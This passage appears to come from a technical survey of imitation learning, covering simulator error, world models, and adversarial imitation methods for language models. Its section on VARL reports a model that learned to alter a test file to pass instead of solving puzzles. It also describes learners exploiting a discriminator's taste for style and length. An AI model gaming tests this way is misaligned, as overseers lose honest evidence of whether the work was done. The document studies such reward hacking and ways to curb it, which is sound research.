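The order matters because the states reached at step $h$ depend only on the earlier policies. Those states stay the same while OVI trains the policy for step $h$, so the expert's answers remain relevant.

If the expert's true $Q$ function is among the candidates $\mathcal{Q}$ and a run's total reward is at most 1, the number of questions needed for an imitation gap of $\varepsilon$ is of order

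$$\frac{H^5 \log|A| \log|\mathcal{Q}|}{\varepsilon^4},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. The number of possible policies does not appear in this bound, which is its main attraction. The bound is too large to serve as a forecast. For 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor $H^5/\varepsilon^4$ alone is $10^{18}$. If any mixture of two candidate $Q$ functions is also a candidate, the bound grows only with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

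### Why recordings are not enough for a value-based learner

Suppose a run has two steps. The driver first takes the left or the right road, which are equally good, and the expert always goes left. The right road leads to a second decision, where only one of two options earns the reward. The learner has two candidate value functions, which agree on everything in the recordings and differ only on which option is correct on the right road.

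A learner that chooses actions only from its estimated values does not favor the left-hand road, so it goes right half the time. It then guesses wrong half the time, so it loses the reward in a quarter of its runs. More recordings do not help, because the expert never goes right. Asking the expert once what to do on the right-hand road would be enough. Viano and colleagues prove that all offline methods that choose actions this way lose at least one quarter in a problem of this size, even with unlimited demonstrations.

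Cloning avoids the trap by copying "left", but it has to learn the expert's choice in every starting state. Viano and colleagues prove that in larger problems of this kind, any method restricted to recordings needs on the order of $|S|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, even with only two candidate value functions. For 1,000 states and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 100,000. The requirement can disappear if the expert's runs cover enough of the states the learner might reach, but Viano and colleagues do not expect this to be common in practice.

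These proofs compare learning from recordings with learning by asking the expert questions. A simulator alone would show the learner where the right-hand road leads, but not what the expert would do there. A matching learner could use the simulator to stay on the left-hand road, where the recorded runs are. The proofs do not determine how much a simulator could help in general if the learner can represent only the expert's value function.

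### Small networks in four control tasks

Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four simple control tasks, including CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The expert and learner networks all had two hidden layers. The experts had 64 units in each layer, and the learners had 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. For CartPole, the smallest learner has about 20 parameters and the largest about 4,600. Cloning and SPOIL, an offline method based on value functions, received ten demonstrations. DAgger and OVI had ten rounds in which the expert labeled the learner's runs. The researchers averaged the results over 50 training runs.

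With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI had the best results at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI, most clearly on CartPole and on Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing itself up. Neither querying the expert nor using value functions is enough to explain OVI's advantage, because DAgger also queried the expert and SPOIL also used value functions.

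The experiments used a simplified version of OVI with a single policy for all steps, and the proof does not directly apply to it. In the version with the guarantee, the final policy combines many $Q$ functions and differs from step to step, so it is not necessarily a small program even if each network is small. The tasks are also much easier than controlling a humanoid. None of the compared methods matched the expert's states with a simulator, so the results do not show whether GAIL or GUITAR would have worked equally well with a small network.

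OVI is also unsuitable if the learner has to behave like the expert, not just score as well. It can match the expert's total reward while visiting different states, as it did in Viano and colleagues' artificial problem. A different route that is just as fast may be acceptable for a delivery van, but a model meant to predict which streets taxi drivers will use would be wrong if it chose such a route for drivers who habitually take another.

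## What happens when the simulator is wrong?

A simulator can mislead an imitation learner in three ways. It may predict the effects of actions inaccurately. It may be accurate for the learner but not for an expert with a different body or environment, so that no policy available to the learner reproduces the recorded states. Or it may be a network trained only on the demonstrations, with no data on what happens in states the expert never visited.

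### How a small error grows

Let $\hat P$ be the simulator's transition operator. Suppose that for every state and action, half the total difference between its next-state probabilities and the true ones is at most $\eta$. Now run one policy in the simulator and in the real world, with chance events falling out the same way as far as possible. The two runs separate with probability at most $\eta$ per transition, so by step $h$ they have separated with probability at most $(h-1)\eta$. The occupancy measures at that step cannot differ by more than this. Adding up over the run gives

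$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{s,a} \bigl| d_h^{\pi,\hat P}(s,a) - d_h^{\pi}(s,a) \bigr| \le \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\eta,$$

where $d_h^{\pi,\hat P}$ is the policy's occupancy measure in the simulator. Ross and Bagnell's bound for cloning counts steps in the same way, except that there the learner makes the mistakes. With $\eta = 0.001$, the predicted total reward can be off by about 5 steps' worth over 100 steps, and by about 20 over 200.

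This error adds to the imitation gap twice. First, the expert's own policy no longer matches the real recordings when run in the simulator, so the learner may choose a different policy. Second, that policy behaves differently in the real world than in the simulator. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the gap can therefore reach $H(H-1)\eta$, or about 10 steps' worth of reward in the 100-step case.

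*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a less pessimistic version that averages the simulator's error over the states the learner visits in the real world, so errors in states it never reaches don't count.

### Changing the steering on Verge

Suppose the car's simulator is right about everything except steering on Verge. In the simulator, steering there returns the car to Road only half the time and otherwise puts it in Ditch. The expert spends 0.1% of its steps on Verge, so the average error on its path is only 0.05% per step. Yet in the simulator the expert's policy spends 2.4 steps per run in Ditch, while in reality it spends none there.

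The learner still steers, because driving straight looks even worse, and it loses nothing. A simulator that swaps the effects of the two actions on Verge does more harm. The table shows what a learner with five clean recordings would do, with mismatches and gaps in steps per run:

| Simulator's version of Verge | Best-matching policy | Mismatch in simulator | Real imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
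| Correct | Steer | 0.1 | 0 |
| Steering works half the time | Steer | 2.5 | 0 |
| Effects of the two actions swapped | Drive straight | 0.1 | 4.7 |

The swapped simulator produces as good a match to the expert's states as the correct one, so a close match in simulation is not evidence that a policy will work outside it. The learner also searches for the policy whose predicted states best match the expert's, so it tends to favor bad policies that look good because of simulator errors. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem, known as model exploitation, as a central difficulty for methods that plan in a learned model.

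### Fitting the model to whole runs

A model is usually trained to predict each recorded next state from the previous state and action. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting error can grow with the square of the horizon, which is why some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

In their 2020 comparison of behavior cloning and GAIL, Xu and colleagues point out that learning a model of the environment is also imitation learning. The model has to reproduce the environment's response to a state and an action, so training it to predict one step ahead amounts to behavior cloning of the environment. They propose training the model the way GAIL trains a policy. The policy that collected the data runs inside the model, and a discriminator compares the resulting combinations of state, action and next state with the real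 ones.

This helps because small errors are easier to notice once they accumulate. In the simulator where steering works half the time, the one-step error averages only 0.05%. Over whole runs, the same flaw puts the car in Ditch, a state that never appears in the recordings, on 2.4% of its steps. Once the model matches whole runs, the effect of its remaining error on the predicted total reward grows in proportion to the horizon rather than the square of the horizon.

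This guarantee is strongest for the policy that collected the data. Luo and colleagues note that the bound has another term for the difference between that policy and the one being evaluated, and this term still grows with the square of the horizon. If the expert collected the data and always steered, matching its runs doesn't test how the simulator handles driving straight. Matching runs also takes more data than one-step fitting to reach the same numerical error.

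### Correcting a simulator with real runs

Robot engineers usually start with a physics simulator and then have to deal with its errors. *ASAP* (2025), a project on agile humanoid robots, recorded the real robot's movements and replayed the same actions in simulation, where the robot drifted away from the recorded path. The project then trained a second policy to adjust each simulated action so that the simulated robot followed the real one. If $f$ is the original simulator and $\Delta a$ is the adjustment, the corrected simulator is

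$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t + \Delta a_t).$$

The main policy continues its training in the corrected simulator. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) found that separate corrections for groups of similar motions fit better than one correction for all of them.

Corrections are not always necessary. *BeyondMimic* (2025) reports strong transfer to a real humanoid without them. It credits accurate modeling, limited random variation of the simulator during training, and fast control software. The robot still failed occasionally when its estimate of its own state drifted, for example while getting up from the ground.

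Corrections to a simulator are limited by the real runs they are based on. For example, swapping the two actions on Verge would repair the car's simulator, but an engineer would first need a real run that reached Verge.

### If the expert had a different body

Even with an exact simulator of its own world, the learner may be unable to reproduce the expert's states. Burnwal and colleagues list wear, battery charge, floor friction and load as reasons why two robots of the same make respond differently. Human demonstrators also differ from robots in their joints, size and ways of carrying out the task, according to *ImMimic* (2025).

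Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, work out how much this can cost. They compare two learners that use maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. One gets its demonstrations from an expert in the learner's own environment, with transitions $P_L$, and the other from an expert in a different environment, with transitions $P_E$. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, their expected totals differ by at most

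$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \bigl| P_L(s' \mid s,a) - P_E(s' \mid s,a) \bigr|.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total difference of 0.002 ($\eta = 0.001$), this is about 20 steps' worth of reward, out of a possible 100.

Their smallest example shows where the loss comes from. At the start of a run, one action leads to a good place and the other to a bad one, and the run stays there. In the expert's environment, the good action fails 10% of the time. In the learner's, it never fails. The expert always chooses the good action but ends up in the bad place in a tenth of its runs, so a learner that matches its states deliberately chooses the bad action a tenth of the time. If the good place earns 1 per step and the bad one 0, this costs 10 steps' worth of reward over 100 steps. (The paper calls its bound tight, but the loss in this example grows only linearly with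 the horizon.)

The paper's remedy adds an opponent that takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step:

1. Compute how often the learner and opponent together visit each state in the learner's environment.
2. Adjust the learned reward to bring these visits closer to the expert's.
3. Train the learner to raise the new reward and the opponent to lower it, then repeat.

In the example, an opponent with a 10% share accounts for all the visits to the bad place during training, so the learner always chooses the good action. After training, it acts alone and loses nothing.

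In grid worlds, the standard method got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward. With little mismatch, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because it was too conservative. The main comparison used the best-performing value of $\alpha$, but without the true reward, an engineer would have to set $\alpha$ from a rough estimate of how much the two environments differ.

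### Aiming for states the learner can reach

*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) considers an expert that crosses a grid diagonally and a learner that can only move horizontally or vertically. The learner can follow the same general path, but it can't reproduce any of the expert's moves. A discriminator that compares moves can identify the learner every time, so its scores no longer indicate which of the learner's moves are better.

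An intermediate policy, the advisor, is therefore trained to choose an action in each of the expert's states. The advisor gets a high score if its action leads to a state close to the expert's next state. On the grid, that would be a cell next to the diagonal. The learner then matches the expert's states paired with the advisor's actions, which are all possible in the learner's environment.

Gangwani and colleagues measure closeness by training one network to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialized network on the expert's moves. The outputs match near those moves and differ farther away, so a slightly different move still gets partial credit. On five simulated locomotion tasks with altered physics, the method compared well with its competitors in many but not all cases. It would help less if the learner couldn't get near the expert's states.

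### Models that have seen only success

A model trained on demonstrations can be accurate on the expert's path and still predict the effects of other actions poorly. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, tested this by slightly changing a simulated robot's actions and comparing the predicted effect with the real one. They trained the part of a world model that predicts motion on 100,000 interactions, either from successful demonstrations or from demonstrations with noise added to the actions. Both versions predicted states about equally well, but the one trained with noise was more accurate about the effects of changed actions, by about 16% when pushing a cube and about 48% when inserting a peg. Spreading the same number of interactions evenly over the workspace gave the worst results on both measures, so varied data alone does not make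 a model accurate.

Large published world models have a similar weakness. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations and ran them to see which failed. On a simulated benchmark, a model further trained on the official data rated 80% of 484 failures as likely successes. Training on the altered runs as well cut this to an average of 38% across four models. On a physical arm, the rate of success-like predictions fell from 90% to 33%. But on the simulated benchmark, the main model trained this way also rated 38% of successful runs as failures, up from 31%, and the robot's own success rate did not improve.

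Another repair did improve the robot's performance. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) compared policies trained in a world model before and after the model was repaired with simulated examples of different actions taken from the same state. Each policy was tested in 50 real trials in each of four scenes, and the operator did not know which policy was running. The success rate rose from 46.0% to 76.5%.

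These repairs need data that good demonstrations don't contain. *WALL-SS* (2026) recommends human corrections because they start from the states where an imperfect policy gets into trouble. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) trains a world model and reward on both the demonstrations and the cloned policy's runs, so that the robot can plan how to recover from its own mistakes.

### Staying where the model is reliable

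If no more data are available, the learner can avoid places where the model is uncertain. MILO, introduced by Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, uses a small set of expert data and a large set of recorded transitions from a worse policy. It works in three steps:

1. Train several models on the transitions.
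2. Give each state-action pair a penalty that rises with the disagreement between the models.
3. Match the expert's visits inside the learned model while keeping the total penalty small.

With a large enough penalty, the learner never overrates a policy because of model error. The expert's penalty depends only on the model's uncertainty along the expert's path, and the learner picks a policy whose penalized score is at least as good as the expert's. The guarantee therefore depends on the model's average uncertainty along that path, $\bar\sigma$, rather than its accuracy everywhere. The imitation gap is at most $8H^2\bar\sigma$ plus a term that grows linearly with the horizon and shrinks with more expert data.

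In a test on Humanoid, MILO learned from 100 of the expert's state-action pairs and a million transitions from a policy whose score was 46% of the expert's. It imitated the expert successfully, while behavior cloning failed both with the expert pairs alone and with all the data.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, add a similar penalty to inverse reinforcement learning. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, looks for the reward whose best penalized policy makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. They compared it with cloning and with CLARE, another offline method that uses a learned model. "Medium" transitions come from a half-trained policy, and "mixed" ones also include expert data:

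| Task | Expert | Cloning | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, mixed | CLARE, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,512 | 2,801 | 2,453 | 3,347 | 3,350 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,175 | 4,472 | 7,641 | 11,231 | 623 |
| Walker2d | 5,384 | 2,329 | 3,989 | 4,201 | 960 |

Offline ML-IRL did better on every task when the transitions covered the expert's states. With medium data on Hopper, it scored below cloning, but scores varied enough between training runs that this may be chance. CLARE scored far below cloning on the other two tasks. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to CLARE's objective rather than its model, because the objective is to match all the collected data, most of which did not come from the expert.

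Wei and colleagues learn the reward and the model together instead of designing a penalty, and outside the data they train the policy against the worst plausible transitions. Their method outperformed earlier offline methods on simulated robots. But being cautious doesn't help rank two actions if the data contain neither. With five clean recordings of the car, for example, steering and driving straight on Verge are equally uncertain.

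A cautious learner that collects its own real data also avoids the states it needs to learn about. Chen and colleagues address this problem with RECON, which lets a second policy act for 150 of every 500 real steps. That policy seeks out states where the model is uncertain but predicts that the main policy can return to expert-like behavior. When the second policy was added to the same cautious method, success rose from 41% to 100% in one maze but fell from 75% to 70% on a handle-pressing task. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

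### When cloning is safer

An inaccurate simulator does the most damage when it makes the worse of two actions look better and the learner follows it instead of the recordings. In the swapped car simulator, matching loses 4.7 steps' worth of reward, compared with 2.4 for a cloned policy that chooses at random on Verge. With 31 demonstrations, the recordings probably show the expert steering there, so cloning loses almost nothing. Raw matching would still drive straight, because the simulator predicts that steering leads to Ditch. A learner that copies recorded actions wherever it has them, as MIMIC-MD does, would steer.

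The damage can also grow exponentially. In the steering example from Simchowitz and colleagues, the car's distance from its course is multiplied by 1.05 or −1.05 at each step. If the simulator has the wrong sign, the learner's correction doubles the multiplier to 2.1 in size instead of canceling it. After ten steps, the car is about 1,700 times as far from its course as it was at the start, compared with 1.6 times for a car that makes no correction.

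The guarantees suggest roughly how accurate the model must be. MILO's bound can be smaller than cloning's $\varepsilon H^2$ only if the model's average uncertainty on the expert's path is below $\varepsilon/8$, where $\varepsilon$ is cloning's error rate. Where cloning's error grows only linearly with the horizon, as in Foster and colleagues' analysis, the model must be even more accurate. These are worst-case bounds, so a less accurate model may still beat cloning in practice, but an engineer can't count on it.

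Replaying the recorded actions in the simulator and comparing the resulting states is an easy check, but it covers only the expert's path. Even the swapped simulator would pass it on five clean recordings of the car. To find that error, an engineer needs runs that leave the road, such as failed attempts, human corrections or supervised trials of the learner's own policy.

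## Does the same method work for language models?

A language model has an exact simulator. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. This rule is known, and applying it takes almost no computation. The horizon is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. The expert may be a person or a larger model, and a demonstration is a prompt with the expert's answer.

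Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a language model on examples, is behavior cloning with the log loss. It makes each recorded token more likely, given the tokens before it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Each text has only one history, so the states form a tree. With 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens, and almost every prefix longer than a few words occurs only once in the data, so MIMIC-MD's covered states would be little more than the recordings themselves. Raw matching would fail too, because two large samples from the same writer have almost no complete texts in common. A discriminator therefore has to generalize from one text to another, and its results depend heavily on which features of a text it uses.

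A language model's mistakes are also harder to undo. The car can steer back from Verge, but a wrong token stays in the text. The usual argument for practice is that the learner finds out how to recover. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this argument does not obviously apply to a model that cannot delete what it wrote. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are a partial exception, because they can notice that an idea fails and try another, and only the final answer counts.

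The transitions are known only while the model generates text without using outside tools. If it runs a program or searches the web, the result becomes part of the state. The learner usually cannot predict that result and can only sample it, as a robot learner samples a simulator.

### Why a learned reward might add nothing

If the transitions are known and trivial to compute, it is not obvious what a model could gain from practicing on its own text. Swamy and colleagues study this mainly for preference data, where people mark which of two answers is better. One approach trains the policy directly on these labeled pairs. The other first trains a reward model to predict the preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to maximize the reward model's score. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling from the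 policy adds none.

Under idealized conditions, the two approaches give the same policy. Suppose the reward for a complete answer $y$ must have the form $r(y) = \log \pi(y)$ for some policy $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy whose reward fits the preferences best. The second stage maximizes expected reward plus entropy. As in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which here equals $\hat\pi(y)$. Reinforcement learning therefore returns $\hat\pi$, the same policy that direct training finds.

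Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrations. A method called SPIN makes the expert's answers more likely and the learner's own answers less likely. In a simple version of SPIN, the second part has no effect on average, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

What remains is the update for supervised fine-tuning.

### Why it helps anyway

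In practice, the two-stage approach usually does better than direct training. Swamy and colleagues tested both on summarization, using the same preference data, starting model and training loss. For the two-stage version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy on the best and the worst. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of direct training, and the advantage was similar at every data set size they tried. Adding prompts nearly tripled the number of sampled pairs but made almost no difference, so the advantage probably does not come from having more samples.

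Their explanation is that good answers are often easier to recognize than to write. A program that scores routes through a maze only has to check that each one reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction in every cell. Similarly, a language model's next-token probabilities have to reflect all the ways the text could continue, as a $Q$ function does, while a reward model only scores the finished text. Learning a simple reward first limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. This is consistent with the theorem, because two sets can correspond one to one and still differ in which members are easy to learn from limited data.

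If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. When summaries had only two words, the two-stage approach gained at most about one percentage point. It gained nothing when summaries were scored by word overlap with a reference summary. A judge would have to know the reference to predict that score, and a model that knows the reference can write it out. Both results fit the explanation, though the changed tasks may differ from ordinary summarization in other ways. The experiments also used preferences rather than demonstrations.

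### Imitating a model that hides its probabilities

If the learner had access to the expert's token probabilities, it could generate its own answers and compare each token with what the expert would have written, much as DAgger does. Companies often sell access only to a model's text, however. The learner can then fine-tune on the expert's answers, but it gets no feedback on its own answers.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use a discriminator to provide that feedback. Their method, GAD (generative adversarial distillation), applies the idea of GAIL to whole answers. For each prompt $x$, the discriminator gives the expert's answer $y_E$ and the learner's answer $y$ a score each. Its training loss is

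$$-\log \sigma\bigl( D(x, y_E) - D(x, y) \bigr),$$

which is small when the expert's answer scores higher. Unlike GAIL's $D$, this score is not a probability. The learner writes eight answers per prompt, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average scores more likely.

The expert was GPT-5-Chat, and the data were its answers to about 200,000 prompts from a chat website. GPT-4o graded the learners' answers to 500 other prompts, and gave the expert itself 51.7:

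| Learner | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also did better on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning sometimes made the learner worse. In almost all comparisons, human graders preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

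Part of the gain may come from length. The 14B learner's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 319 after fine-tuning and 329 for the expert. The instructions to GPT-4o listed level of detail as a criterion. When an imitator scores higher than its expert, that also suggests the grade measures something other than similarity to the expert.

### Learning to reason from answers alone

Many demonstrations give a question and a good answer but not the reasoning in between. Training a model that reasons before answering to fit such data exactly with the log loss would require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to the recorded answer, and there are far too many. It is easier to let the model generate its own reasoning and score the answer it reaches.

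RARO, introduced by Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, does this with one language model in two roles:

1. As the learner, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. As the discriminator, it receives the question with the expert's answer and the learner's, reasons about them, and either names the expert's answer or outputs "tie".
3. In most of the experiments, the discriminator gets a reward of 1 for naming the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The learner gets 1 if the discriminator picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
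4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles at once.

The tie option matters when the answers are about equally good. A discriminator that is right 52% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52 by choosing an answer and 0.55 by declaring a tie. When it declares a tie, the learner gets a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains harder mathematics problems, and the third task is to write a poem from a short description. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one:

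| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

A *verifier* is a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The other methods that didn't use a verifier included fine-tuning on explanations the model wrote for the expert's answers, and rewarding reasoning that made the expert's answer more likely.

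RARO outperforms the fine-tuned model on Countdown only when it has enough tokens to reason. The fine-tuned model solved 40.7% of the problems whatever the token limit, while RARO solved 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens and 61.3% with 4,096. The RARO model had learned to try combinations, check whether the result was too high or too low, and continue. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps.

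### Scoring the reasoning itself

If the demonstrations do include reasoning, the discriminator can score it token by token. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this with R-AIRL, which uses AIRL's reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$. The paper compares three versions, in which the discriminator scores only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token.

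The experiments trained three models on each of three data sets: school arithmetic (GSM8K), medical questions (MedReason) and a broad set of difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro). The version that scores only the last token beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. The gains on GSM8K were large, for example from 70.1% to 85.8% correct with Qwen2.5-7B. On the other two data sets, the two methods differed by at most four percentage points.

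Scoring every token was less reliable, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the individual scores. The policy update also makes little use of the per-token scores, because it averages them over each answer and applies the same adjustment to all its tokens.

The detailed scores are more useful for finding mistakes. When the researchers inserted one arithmetic error into a correct solution, the largest drop in the score came within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. This test favored the discriminator because it had seen similar artificial errors in training. The learned reward also helps choose among answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 was better than picking at random in 26 of 27 comparisons.

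### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

A verifier can miss important qualities. A program that repairs faulty code may pass every test by rewriting the whole function when the programmer wanted a small correction. VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the verifier's score by the discriminator's. A correct answer receives a reward equal to $D$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it, and an incorrect answer receives nothing.

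They tested VARL on three tasks:

- In bug fixing, it raised the share of working repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the changes about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the verifier alone also raised accuracy, but the model rewrote the code from scratch.
- In story writing, a language model's preference took the place of the verifier. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.
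- Countdown-Code is a number puzzle in which the model can also pass by altering the test file. VARL raised the share of puzzles it really solved from 20% to 60% and cheated about 1% of the time. With the verifier alone, the model learned to alter the tests and stopped solving puzzles.

The third result shows why multiplying the rewards is safer than adding them. Suppose the model honestly solves one puzzle in five, and the discriminator gives honest attempts 0.5 and attempts that alter the tests 0.02. Cheating then earns more than honest work if the rewards are added (1.02 versus an average of 0.7), but less if they are multiplied (0.02 versus an average of 0.1).

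A tenth of the demonstrations in this task contained cheating. The discriminator still discouraged it, because it scores a behavior by how often the expert does it compared with the learner. If the learner cheated 90% of the time, an ideal discriminator would give cheating a score of only 0.1. If most of the demonstrations contained cheating, the discriminator would not discourage it in this way.

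A common alternative is to penalize the learner for departing from the fine-tuned model's token probabilities. On Countdown-Code, the learner still cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength Damani and colleagues tried. They suggest this is because a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

### When the discriminator learns style

The main danger in all these methods is that the discriminator, which is trained to tell the expert's answers from the learner's, detects the expert's style and ignores the quality of the answer. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GAD's ideal score is the same kind of log-ratio as in GAIL, the logarithm of the expert's probability of an answer divided by the learner's, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose the expert uses headings in 80%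 of its answers and the learner in 20%. Other things being equal, an answer with headings then scores $\log 16$, or about 2.8 points, more than one without, even if the headings don't help the reader. If style alone identifies the expert, the discriminator can do its task without checking the reasoning, and the learner can raise its score by changing its style.

The learner can also produce text that scores well but doesn't resemble the expert's. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fine-tuned model's answers, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the learner wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the expert's. This did not happen when they kept updating the discriminator during training, as GAD normally does. But GAD's answers were still about a third longer than the expert's in the 14B case, so the updates may have limited the problem without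 removing it.

The discriminator also needs initial training. For Qwen2.5-7B, GAD scored 50.8 when both networks first trained on the expert's answers. When only the discriminator skipped this step, GAD scored 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning.

**Keeping old answers.** A discriminator that trains only on the latest answers may stop recognizing earlier faults, and the learner can then return to them. Cai and colleagues saw the learner cycle through a fixed set of tricks this way, so they draw half of the discriminator's examples from earlier in training. Without the older examples, the discriminator's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the discriminator eventually output a tie every time. Accuracy on DeepMath with the 1.5B model was 35.4% without them, compared with 41.3% for the full method. Even the full method oscillated on poetry, although its scores rose overall.

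Ma and colleagues made a similar change to GAD, filling half of each discriminator batch with older pairs of answers while the learner still trained only on new ones. This raised scores on chat benchmarks by one to two percentage points. The discriminator also did worse than chance on new answers only once, down from six times. The older answers introduce some bias because they no longer represent the current learner. Ma and colleagues prove that the reward becomes more accurate, assuming that this bias is smaller than the reduction in noise.

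RARO's discriminator compares answers and has to reason before it chooses. When Cai and colleagues removed the reasoning step, the discriminator always declared a tie, and accuracy fell to 35.9%. When it judged each answer separately, accuracy was 36.9%. These results show that both comparison and reasoning help, but not that they make the discriminator rely less on style.

Fanconi and colleagues tested for style more directly. Their discriminator treats the learner's reasoning as a good example if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's. They also alter numbers and symbols in the expert's reasoning and use the result as bad examples. The learner's style then appears in both good and bad examples, as does the expert's, so style no longer separates them.

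On GSM8K with a 3B model, grouping the examples by final answer raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. Adding the altered reasoning barely changed accuracy but made the reward better at choosing among several answers. With both changes, the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

This is the clearest evidence that a countermeasure works, but it depends on a check that is close to a verifier. The expert's final answer on GSM8K is normally correct, so comparing an answer with the expert's is much like checking whether it is correct. Reinforcement learning with a real verifier scored higher than R-AIRL in all nine cases. The comparison can't be used for a poem or an essay, where good answers differ.

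In the story task, Damani and colleagues had another language model summarize each story's plot, tone and style, and showed the discriminator only the summaries. A discriminator that read the full stories relied heavily on length. The length of the learner's stories then varied sharply during training, and the preference score was lower. Summaries made training steadier, but someone has to decide what to include in them, much as Abbeel and Ng had to choose features for their driver. The discriminator cannot correct a fault that the summary leaves out.
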